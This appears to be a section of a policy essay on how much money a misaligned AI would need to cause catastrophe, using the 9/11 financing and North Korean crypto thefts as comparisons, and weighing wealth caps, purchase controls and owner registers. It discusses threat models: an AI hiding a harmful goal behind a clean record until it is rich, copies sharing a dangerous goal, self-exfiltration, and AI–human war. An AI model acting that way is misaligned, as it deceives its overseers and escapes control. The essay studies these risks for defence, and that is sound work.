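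### Why don't billionaires buy catastrophes?

Thousands of people have enough money for most of the actions in the first table. Forbes counted 3,428 billionaires in 2026, worth $20.1 trillion in total, an average of $5.9 billion each. On paper, the average billionaire could pay for two training runs the size of Grok 4's, even at the higher cost estimate. Few, if any, billionaires have tried to cause a catastrophe, and we would expect to have seen more trouble if $1 billion were enough to make someone a serious threat.

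This record is good evidence that a lack of money is not the only thing stopping people from attempting a catastrophe. Suppose that 3,000 people had each held $1 billion for ten years, and that none had made an attempt. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate would be at most about 3 attempts in 30,000 person-years, or one a year for every 10,000 billionaires. Intent must be rare among the very rich, and skill may be rare too. Aum Shinrikyo had $1 billion and the intent to kill, but its biological programme failed.

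There are three reasons to doubt that AI systems would be equally safe. One is that a capable AI may have the necessary skills itself, while a billionaire has to find experts, persuade them and trust them. This advantage varies by task. The evidence that AI helps novices is much clearer for biology problems done at a computer than for laboratory work, so AI might make up for a lack of programmers long before it can make up for a lack of experienced laboratory staff.

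Another is that billionaires are separate people with different aims, while copies of one AI model could share a flaw. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and its developer runs 10,000 copies. If the copies were as independent as people are, we should expect about ten to be dangerous. If they all share the model's goals, there is a 99.9% chance that none is dangerous and a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 are. A long record of good behaviour by other models would be weak evidence about which of these had happened.

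Finally, billionaires have families, reputations and freedom to protect. Salib and Goldstein hope that property would also give AIs something to lose, but it would deter an AI only if the AI cared about what the law can take. Whether an AI would want to do harm is still an open question, and the answer can't be inferred from its bank balance or from how rich people behave.

Estimates of billionaires' wealth also show how poorly large stocks of wealth are measured. Altrata, a firm that tracks wealthy people, counted just under 3,800 billionaires worth a total of $15.1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). It counted more people than Forbes but $5 trillion less wealth. That difference is 100 times the reference figure, even though these are some of the most closely watched fortunes in the world. The estimates have different dates and methods, which may explain much of the gap.

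### Opponents can spend too

An AI's opponents could match its spending. If it spent $1 billion lobbying on AI policy and they spent $130 million, it would account for 88% of the total. If they raised their spending to $1 billion, its share would fall to 50%. They would have good reason to do so, and companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute could easily afford it.

Opponents can also raise the fixed cost of a threshold action through guards, better computer security and checks on customers. These measures don't compete with the AI's spending as rival lobbyists do, but they make the action impossible if they raise its cost above what the AI can afford.

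This reply is weaker against covert threats, because a hidden spender may face no extra opposition until it has succeeded. Defence can also cost much more than attack. If an attacker might choose any of 1,000 sites, and protecting each costs $1 million, the defenders have to spend $1 billion, while the attacker pays for a single attempt. There is usually time to respond in contests such as lobbying, but a threshold action may be over before anyone starts to respond.

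### The scarcest input

Most dangerous plans need several things at once. Suppose each attempt at some plan takes $1 million, one specialist and ten people who will keep quiet. An AI with $500 million, three specialists and ten such people can make only one attempt at a time. Another $500 million would change nothing, but finding ten more reliable people would allow a second attempt. The number of attempts is:

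The smallest of (money ÷ $1 million), (specialists ÷ 1) and (reliable people ÷ 10)

The same is roughly true when the inputs are uncertain. Suppose a plan works only if the AI has enough money (99% likely), enough compute (90%), enough skill (50%) and helpers who stay loyal (10%). If these are independent, the chance of success is their product, about 4.5%. Making the money certain would raise that by less than 0.05 percentage points, while raising the chance of loyalty to 50% would bring it to about 22%.

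This is a strong argument against judging danger by wealth alone. In the cases so far, the people involved usually lacked something other than money. Aum lacked practical skill, Doppelganger and similar campaigns lacked an audience, and Russia's hired saboteurs were often careless.

But the scarcest input can change. Money can buy some of the other inputs, by paying for training, experts or a front company, and AI may make some of them plentiful. Once the AI in the first example can do the specialists' work itself, only money and people limit it. If it could also use robots or remote-controlled equipment instead of most of the people, money would be the main limit. A sum that is harmless today because its owner lacks skill could therefore become dangerous later without growing.

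In one case, a few hundred thousand dollars was enough because the plotters already had everything else they needed. In another, stolen billions went to a state that already had a weapons programme.

### The September 11 attacks

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people. They cost al Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000, according to the *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, which Roth, Greenburg and Wille wrote as staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry. $500,000 is 0.001% of the reference figure, or about $26,000 for each of the 19 hijackers.

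About $300,000 passed through the 9/11 hijackers' bank accounts in the United States. They spent most of it on flight lessons, travel and living expenses, and returned about $26,000 to al Qaeda shortly before the attacks. The largest transfer from abroad was $70,000, which a plotter sent from Dubai. He later said that the plot's leader, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, was displeased because such a large payment might alert the security services. The sender wasn't worried, because he worked for a computer wholesaler and knew that Dubai's computer companies often moved such amounts. Some of these details come from interrogations of captured al Qaeda members, and the 9/11 Commission warned that the truthfulness of those captives was hard to assess.

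None of the transfers raised serious suspicion. Roth and colleagues call them "essentially invisible" among the billions of dollars that banks move every day. Banks at the time looked mainly for drug money and large frauds, and the hijackers' payments resembled neither. So the money went unnoticed even in records far more detailed than the national accounts. The records were useful only afterwards, when a copy of the sender's work identity card, kept by one exchange house, helped the FBI to identify him.

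The $500,000 leaves out much of what made the plot possible. The staff did not count the existing camps where Al Qaeda selected and trained the hijackers. The organisation raised about $30 million a year, so the attacks used less than 2% of one year's income. Its largest expense was about $20 million a year to support the Taliban, who gave it a refuge in Afghanistan. Even the full $30 million was only 0.06% of the reference figure.

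Al Qaeda's money came from donors, mostly in the Gulf, and from Islamic charities. Some of the donors did not know where it was going. The Commission's staff found that Osama bin Laden had no significant personal fortune by then, although many people believed he paid for al Qaeda from one.

The case shows that a sum far below any national statistical error can pay for mass murder when the other inputs are in place, but not that an AI could buy those inputs. The hijackers were willing to die for a cause they shared with the people who sent them. The saboteurs Russia hired in Europe worked mainly for money, and few people will accept certain death for a fee. An AI would have to inspire the hijackers' sort of commitment. That is much harder than moving someone's opinion of a policy by a few points, and even those shifts mostly faded within months when AI produced them.

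The plot also relied on a method that few people were guarding against. Airlines have since reinforced cockpit doors, and passengers now know that hijackers may intend to crash the plane, so $500,000 would be very unlikely to achieve the same result today. The plot is also an extreme case, and the many plots that cost as much and failed are less well known, so we can't infer from it what $500,000 usually buys.

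### North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts

North Korea has stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, mainly by breaking into the exchanges where people trade it. Estimates vary because investigators disagree about which thefts to attribute to the country.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which eleven governments set up to track violations of UN sanctions, counts only the thefts it can attribute with a high degree of certainty. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) gives its figures for 2024 and the first nine months of 2025. The analytics firm Chainalysis has a higher total for 2025 up to early December, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* (2025). The US State Department also put thefts in 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement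 on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* gives the figure for 2026 up to 30 October.

| Period | Who counted | Amount stolen | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | MSMT | at least $1.19 billion | 2.4% |
| January to September 2025 | MSMT | at least $1.65 billion | 3.3% |
| January to early December 2025 | Chainalysis | $2.02 billion | 4% |
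| January to October 2026 | TRM Labs | $7.4 billion | 15% |

Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion that North Korea has stolen since 2017, according to TRM Labs. In February 2025, hackers took nearly $1.5 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit. In October 2026, hackers took $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. The FBI blames the same North Korean group, TraderTraitor, for both.

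Such sums are small compared with America's statistical errors but very large for North Korea. The Binance theft alone equaled 22% of the country's GDP in 2025, according to *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026). Like any theft, it would have left American GDP unchanged even if all the money had belonged to Americans.

#### Do the thefts pay for weapons?

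The governments behind MSMT say the thefts help pay for North Korea's weapons. Nearly all the hackers work under bodies that the UN has sanctioned for their part in the country's nuclear and missile programmes, including the ministry for atomic energy and the department that runs the arms industry. MSMT found that North Korean officials had used stablecoins in deals involving military equipment and copper, which is used in ammunition. It estimates that the thefts supplied about a third of the country's foreign-currency revenue in 2024.

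In March 2024, a UN panel similarly reported that cyber activity brought in about half of North Korea's foreign currency and that the money funded weapons, according to DW's *How crypto heists help North Korea fund its nuclear program*. The panel attributed this information to a single, unnamed member state.

This evidence is fairly strong, though much of it rests on intelligence from governments that oppose North Korea. The general claim can be true even if no stolen dollar is traced to a particular missile, because stolen money that pays for fuel imports frees other money for weapons. But North Korea could probably have continued its weapons work without the thefts, at a slower pace. Lee cites an estimate that it has earned $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine.

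#### What happened after the Binance theft

Within weeks of the theft, companies and the US government had frozen more than $2.7 billion of the stolen money, and a court had authorised officials to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of that, according to ABC News' *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026). This shows that opponents can respond quickly, but they had an advantage here that they would lack against a secret buyer, because the victim knew at once that its money was gone.

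Even so, in late October the thieves still held $2.4 billion in currencies that no company can freeze, according to TRM Labs. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes a Justice Department statement from mid-November that the hackers were still laundering stolen money through exchanges and other services. MSMT reports that the hackers converted all the proceeds of the Bybit theft into ordinary money within about seven months. Although the theft from Binance was detected, North Korea kept enough money to pay for most of the actions in the first table.

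#### How close a parallel is it?

An AI could copy some of this more easily than the September 11 attacks. Breaking into an exchange is largely computer work, and the thief needs no legal right to own anything. At the prices above, the $2.02 billion that Chainalysis counted for 2025 would pay for a training run like Grok 4's (at the lower estimate), 10,000 H100s for a year, and 1,000 human agents (at the highest rate), with more than $250 million left over.

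AI may already be helping North Korea steal and launder money. Lee reports that TRM Labs' analysts speculated in April 2026 that North Korean hackers were using AI tools. Greig reports that several security firms have said North Korea and others are using new, automated methods to launder the money from Binance. In November, the FBI blamed North Korea for another scheme that used hijacked messaging accounts and deepfake videos to steal $400 million over 18 months.

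But the hackers have the support of a state. North Korea reportedly selects students who are good at mathematics and science and trains them for three to five years. It also relies on people abroad, including traders in China, to turn cryptocurrency into cash, and has used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money from the thefts and from its workers overseas. Its hackers can work from a country that will not arrest them, and its weapons programme already has the scientists, factories and test sites to use the money. The thefts are therefore evidence that stolen money can strengthen a dangerous organisation, but not that an AI with $2 billion could build one.

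An AI might need less of this support. If it wanted chips and services more than cash, it could look for sellers who accept cryptocurrency, as North Korea has done for some purchases. It would still need to keep its funds from being frozen while it spent them.

North Korea also earns money by placing programmers in remote jobs under false identities. MSMT estimates that 1,000 to 1,500 of them are based in China, with others in at least seven more countries. It reports that helpers in places such as the United States and Japan find them work and pass on their pay. This may suit an AI better than a large theft, because an exchange would notice billions of dollars missing, while an employer who receives good code on time has little reason to ask who wrote it. The wages also look like any others in the employer's books. An AI that could do the same work would need fewer programmers, but for now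 it would probably still need the helpers.

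## What follows for limits on AI wealth?

A wealth cap is hard to set at a useful level. A cap near the $50 billion reference figure would allow almost every action priced in the earlier sections, while one low enough to block the cheapest of them would also forbid ordinary business. Banks, tax offices and sellers keep records far more detailed than the national totals, but these seldom show whether an AI is behind a payment. Controls on particular purchases and a register of AI owners look more useful than a cap, though both would reduce privacy and hinder trade.

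### Where to set a cap

The table assumes that an AI pays for an action out of savings, and it uses the low costs from the earlier sections.

| Cap | Actions the AI could still afford | Ordinary business the cap would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | all of them, even a year of compute at a leading laboratory's level | only the largest companies |
| $1 billion | 10,000 chips for a year, or 1,000 human agents | other large companies |
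| $50 million | a covert influence campaign, an insider's secrets, or 100 lobbyists | many medium-sized companies |
| $1 million | a plot as cheap as the September 11 attacks, or hundreds of saboteurs | a firm that keeps a year's pay for 15 staff in reserve |
| just under $1,000 | none | renting one chip for two weeks |

No cap in the table blocks the dangerous actions without also restricting ordinary business, because both use chips, staff, travel and advertising. A cap in the middle of the range would still do some good. Under a $1 billion cap, for instance, an AI could not pay for a training run like Grok 4's out of its savings.

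But an AI might not need savings. A wealth cap limits how much it holds at one time, not how much it earns or pays in rent. At the lower estimate, that training run costs $1.2 billion over about 24 weeks, or $50 million a week. An AI that earned $50 million a week and paid its rent weekly would never have to hold more than that. Providers often want about a quarter of the rent in advance, which would be $300 million here, so a cap below that amount would hinder the AI somewhat.

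Falling prices would also weaken any fixed cap. Even at the slowest decline Epoch AI found, a $50 million cap that blocked a $263 million computing job today would allow it within a year. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to subtract debts. An AI that bought $1 billion of chips with $960 million of loans would have net wealth of only $40 million but control all the chips.

### Many small owners and one growing fund

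Suppose that one million AI systems each hold $50,000. Together they own:

1,000,000 × $50,000 = $50 billion

None of the million agents is rich. Each has enough savings to rent one H100 for almost two years at $3 an hour. But if each contributed $263, about 0.5% of its savings, together they could rent 10,000 H100s for a year. Epoch AI estimates that chips shipped through 2027 could run at least 33 million agents at once, so a million is also a small number.

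As *How to Count AIs* points out, a new copy has no assets until an existing owner gives it some, so the million systems would first have to earn their $50 billion. It is hard to decide whose holdings to add together when applying a cap. If the law treated all copies of a model as one owner, a popular model working for a million honest shops could exceed the cap. Counting each copy separately could let a million copies with a shared goal each stay under it.

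A single fund could also grow past a limit. To get from $100 million to $50 billion, it has to multiply 500 times. At a growth rate of *g* a year, this takes:

ln(500) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years

Growing that much would take the fund about 65 years at 10% a year, 24 years at 30%, and 9 years if it doubled every year. These are examples, not forecasts, because very few human investors have kept up 30% for 24 years, and doubling for nine years would be extraordinary.

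Fast growth leaves little time to react. A fund that starts with about $100 million and doubles every year passes $1 billion after about three years and four months. A year before it reaches $50 billion, it holds only $25 billion, so accounts that arrived a year late would show half of what it held. The national accounts might never show the growth, because GDP and GDI leave out gains on assets.

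### Records of single transactions

Nobody has to look for an AI's money in GDP, because banks and sellers record individual payments. The reporting thresholds are also tiny compared with the reference figure of $50 billion. US banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, which is one five-millionth of that figure. The comparison with GDP errors might therefore seem irrelevant. These are the main American rules.

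| Record or check | Threshold | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank report of cash transactions | over $10,000 in a day | law |
| Bank report of suspicious activity | $5,000 | law |
| Bank record of a transfer | $3,000 | law |
| Company income tax return | none | law |
| Tax report of payments to a contractor | $2,000 a year | law |
| Names of political donors | over $200 | law |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | none in dollars | proposed in 2024, otherwise mostly voluntary |
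| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | 200 nucleotides (units of DNA), due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | a condition of federal research funding, now under revision; otherwise voluntary |

#### Bank reports

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Adjusting it would have raised the threshold to about $72,880 in 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

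Banks and other institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4% of those in the main federal database. That percentage doesn't show how many crimes the reports helped to solve. An unopened report can also become useful later, as the September 11 payment records did.

Suspicious-activity reports are closer to what an investigator would need, since a bank files one when a transaction looks wrong. Anthony (2026), in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, testimony to Congress from the libertarian Cato Institute, calculates that 0.013% of these reports concern terrorism and 0.04% concern human trafficking. Those crimes are rare, so the low shares do not prove that the system fails. One of the most common reasons for a report is that the bank doesn't know where a customer got the money. That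 might well be true of an AI's account, but it is also true of many innocent ones.

The government has recently been more inclined to relax these rules than to tighten them. In 2020 the Federal Reserve and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, proposed lowering the $3,000 threshold to $250 for transfers into or out of the country. They withdrew the plan on 9 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*. Critics had warned in some of the nearly 3,000 comments that the lower threshold would burden small institutions and push people who send money to their families towards services with less oversight.

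In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said his department might raise the reporting thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). FinCEN estimated that doubling the thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious-activity reports by 21% in 2018, according to an earlier GAO study. Police agencies said they feared losing useful information. For stablecoin issuers, by contrast, the accounting firm BDO (2026) expects new anti-money-laundering rules to take effect by 18 January 2027.

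#### Tax filings

Tax records provide the best measure of how well reporting works. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans misreport only about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports. Reporting by someone other than the taxpayer therefore works very well where it exists. But a company secretly run by an AI could report every dollar correctly, and its tax return would look like any other company's.

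#### Political spending

Similarly, donor lists and lobbying registers name the person or company that paid, but no published figure shows how often that payer is a front for someone else.

#### Rented compute

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities, partly to stop malicious foreigners from training large AI models, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department does not appear to have finalized the rule.

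The binding rules depend on the country where the customer or its parent company is based. Under guidance from 2025, a supplier may need a licence if it knows that its chips or support will help train AI models for a company based in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*). Guidance from May 2026 adds that chip exporters must consider where the user's ultimate parent company is based, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A broader draft rule would have required American approval for AI chip exports worldwide, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026)).

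None of these rules requires checking whether the customer is an AI. There is also no public figure for how many dangerous customers the cloud companies have caught through their own checks.

#### Biological orders

The US government first issued guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, as voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A 2024 framework required anyone with federal money for life-sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed its rules (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

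In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote in a letter that more than 400 days later it was still unclear whether they had. In January 2026 two senators introduced a bill that would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, whoever funds the research (Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). No published statistic shows how often screening has stopped a dangerous order.

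#### How far the records answer the problem

The records show that national totals are the wrong place to look for spending on dangerous AI actions, because a payment of $1 million is too small to notice in GDP. The payment would be easy to see on a bank statement, but the statement would give no reason to single it out from millions of others.

Suppose that one cash report in a million involved an AI's hidden spending, and that software could catch 99% of those reports while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In an average year, with 16.7 million reports, the software would find about 17 real cases and raise 167,000 false alarms. Investigators would have to check about 10,000 people or companies for each real case.

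Different companies also hold different records. A bank has records of transfers, a cloud company of chips and a laboratory supplier of orders, but nobody routinely combines them into a total for one owner. Enforcing a wealth cap would require that total.

### Capping wealth

The best argument for a cap is that it does not require predicting what an AI will buy. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) warns that an AI's economic decisions can affect an unlimited number of people, and that AIs with independent wealth would be a new class of economic actor whose interests might conflict with ours. It suggests that the law should perhaps only let an AI spend limited sums on someone's behalf. A cap would also address the danger Salib and Goldstein take most seriously, that a moderately powerful AI will use its earnings to become so strong that it no longer needs peace with humans.

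The paper's own model also suggests that a cap on AI wealth could make attacking more attractive. An AI in the model prefers trade only because its total gains from trade can exceed the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack. If a cap held those gains to 4,000, the AI would gain more by attacking, however many exchanges it could make. A real cap would have this effect only on an AI that wanted to save, since one that spent its earnings could keep trading without reaching the limit.

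Salib and Goldstein make the same point about AIs as a group with an example of war. Suppose a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting is then worth 40% of the total to each side (0.5 × 80%), so neither has a reason to accept less than that in peace. If the AIs had a 5% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 4% to them. In this model, strict limits on what AIs can own are safe while the AIs are weak, but give them more reason to fight as they grow stronger, which is also when people would most want the limits.

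Confiscating wealth above the cap might do wider damage. guive argues that when a government seizes one group's property, everyone else fears being next and invests less. A legal cap announced in advance would be less alarming than a sudden seizure, but the same fear could still arise if governments kept lowering it.

A low cap could also leave victims without compensation. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that if people could sue AI agents, the agents would need assets that a court could seize. An AI with a $50,000 cap that caused $1 million of damage could pay at most 5% of it.

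### Controlling particular purchases

Controls on purchases avoid most of these problems. A DNA supplier that checks every customer doesn't need to know whether the customer is an AI, how rich it is or who owns it, and the same check stops dangerous people. Purchase controls suit threshold actions particularly well, since refusing to sell a buyer one essential item can block a plan however much money the buyer has left. They would be most practical where there are few sellers, as with clusters of 100,000 chips.

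But controls on specific purchases, such as DNA screening, require someone to foresee which purchases are dangerous. Nobody can sensibly screen every hired driver, rented office or box of office supplies, so these controls would do little against sabotage or an ordinary-looking company with 1,000 staff. Most influence campaigns also consist of writing and advertising that other customers can lawfully buy. To enforce a ban on AI spending in politics, of the kind Salib and Goldstein suggest, officials would first have to establish that the spender was an AI, which DNA screening does not require.

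The checks mainly burden honest customers. A cloud company that verified identities would collect documents from every client the rule covered, and if it also asked what a training run was for, it would learn commercial secrets. Small suppliers and buyers without a long record would find the checks hardest. If each check took a day and 1% of customers gave up, sellers would lose 1% of those sales even if no customer was dangerous. This burden seems justified for screening DNA, where one mistake could kill many people, but not for renting a few chips.

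### Registering AI owners and auditing their accounts

*How to Count AIs* proposes requiring AI agents to act through registered companies with human owners, which would link their money to a named company. Businesses would have to check an agent's credentials before dealing with it. The check would take a fraction of a second, like the one a web browser makes when it connects to a secure site. Businesses that failed to check might share liability for any harm, and unregistered agents would lose access to the ordinary financial system. An AI that had copied itself out of its developer's computers would then struggle to buy chips, because sellers would risk liability by dealing with it.

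Audited accounts would show the total that each owner holds, which transaction records don't. If one person owned all of the million AIs with $50,000 each, auditors could see that in the register. But if the AIs had a million owners, auditors would have to look for payments among them.

There is a case for starting registration early. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that the benefit rises with the share of agents registered, and that an agent which joins late brings no record of who authorised its earlier acts. Voluntary registration would miss important cases, such as that of someone hit by an AI-driven car, who never had the chance to check its credentials.

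The clearest weakness of a register of AI owners is that the AIs with the most to hide have the most reason to stay off it, or to act through a person who claims to be the customer. The register would also be of limited use if an owner could be a company whose own owners were unknown, and recent American policy has cut back ownership reporting. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently ended the requirement for US companies to report who owns them, and said it would delete the information it already had (ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN finalizes rule ending beneficial reporting for U.S. businesses* (2026)). Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still have to report. Several states are suing to restore the requirement and have asked a court to stop the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

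Audits are expensive for small owners. If an audit cost $10,000 a year, it would take a fifth of the savings of an AI with $50,000, and auditing a million such AIs would cost $10 billion a year. Exempting owners with less than $1 million would save that money, but it would also exempt the whole group in the pooling example.

Privacy is a harder question because people will use AI agents to shop, write letters and manage their health, so records about the agents will also be records about them. Anthony complains that the government faces no real oversight or consequences for how it uses bank reports, and the same could happen with records about AI agents. *How to Count AIs* would reduce the intrusion by hiding the human owner's name from trading partners and revealing it only when an investigation required it. It also describes a lighter version that covers only high-risk areas such as finance,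 health care and critical infrastructure.

Salib and Goldstein see less reason to protect the privacy of the AIs themselves. They argue that wars often begin because each side misjudges the other's strength, and that privacy would let AIs develop dangerous abilities unseen. On this view, audited accounts could make conflict less likely even if nobody used them to impose a penalty.

### A limit that rises with a good record

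Governments could combine these policies. They could require screening for the few purchases that are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and use registration to find out what AI owners hold. A wealth limit could then trigger closer supervision instead of being an absolute ceiling. Its exact level would matter less, because an honest business that crossed it would be audited but could keep trading.

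*How to Count AIs* suggests licences that tie a company's size to its record of trustworthiness, and these could work in this way. Suppose a new AI-run company could hold $1 million, and the limit doubled after each year of clean audits. After ten years, the limit would be just over $1 billion. The company would keep a reason to trade and behave well, and regulators would have a decade to learn about it.

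However, a good record is weaker evidence about an AI than about most companies, because an AI with a harmful goal might behave perfectly until it was rich enough to act on it. *How to Count AIs* acknowledges this but argues that such an AI would seek resources anyway, so it is better for it to do so where courts can watch it and confiscate its assets. The article also predicts that other AI-run companies would help stop a rogue AI, since they would profit from a stable legal order. They are less likely to help if many of them run copies of the same model as the rogue, because those copies might share its goal.
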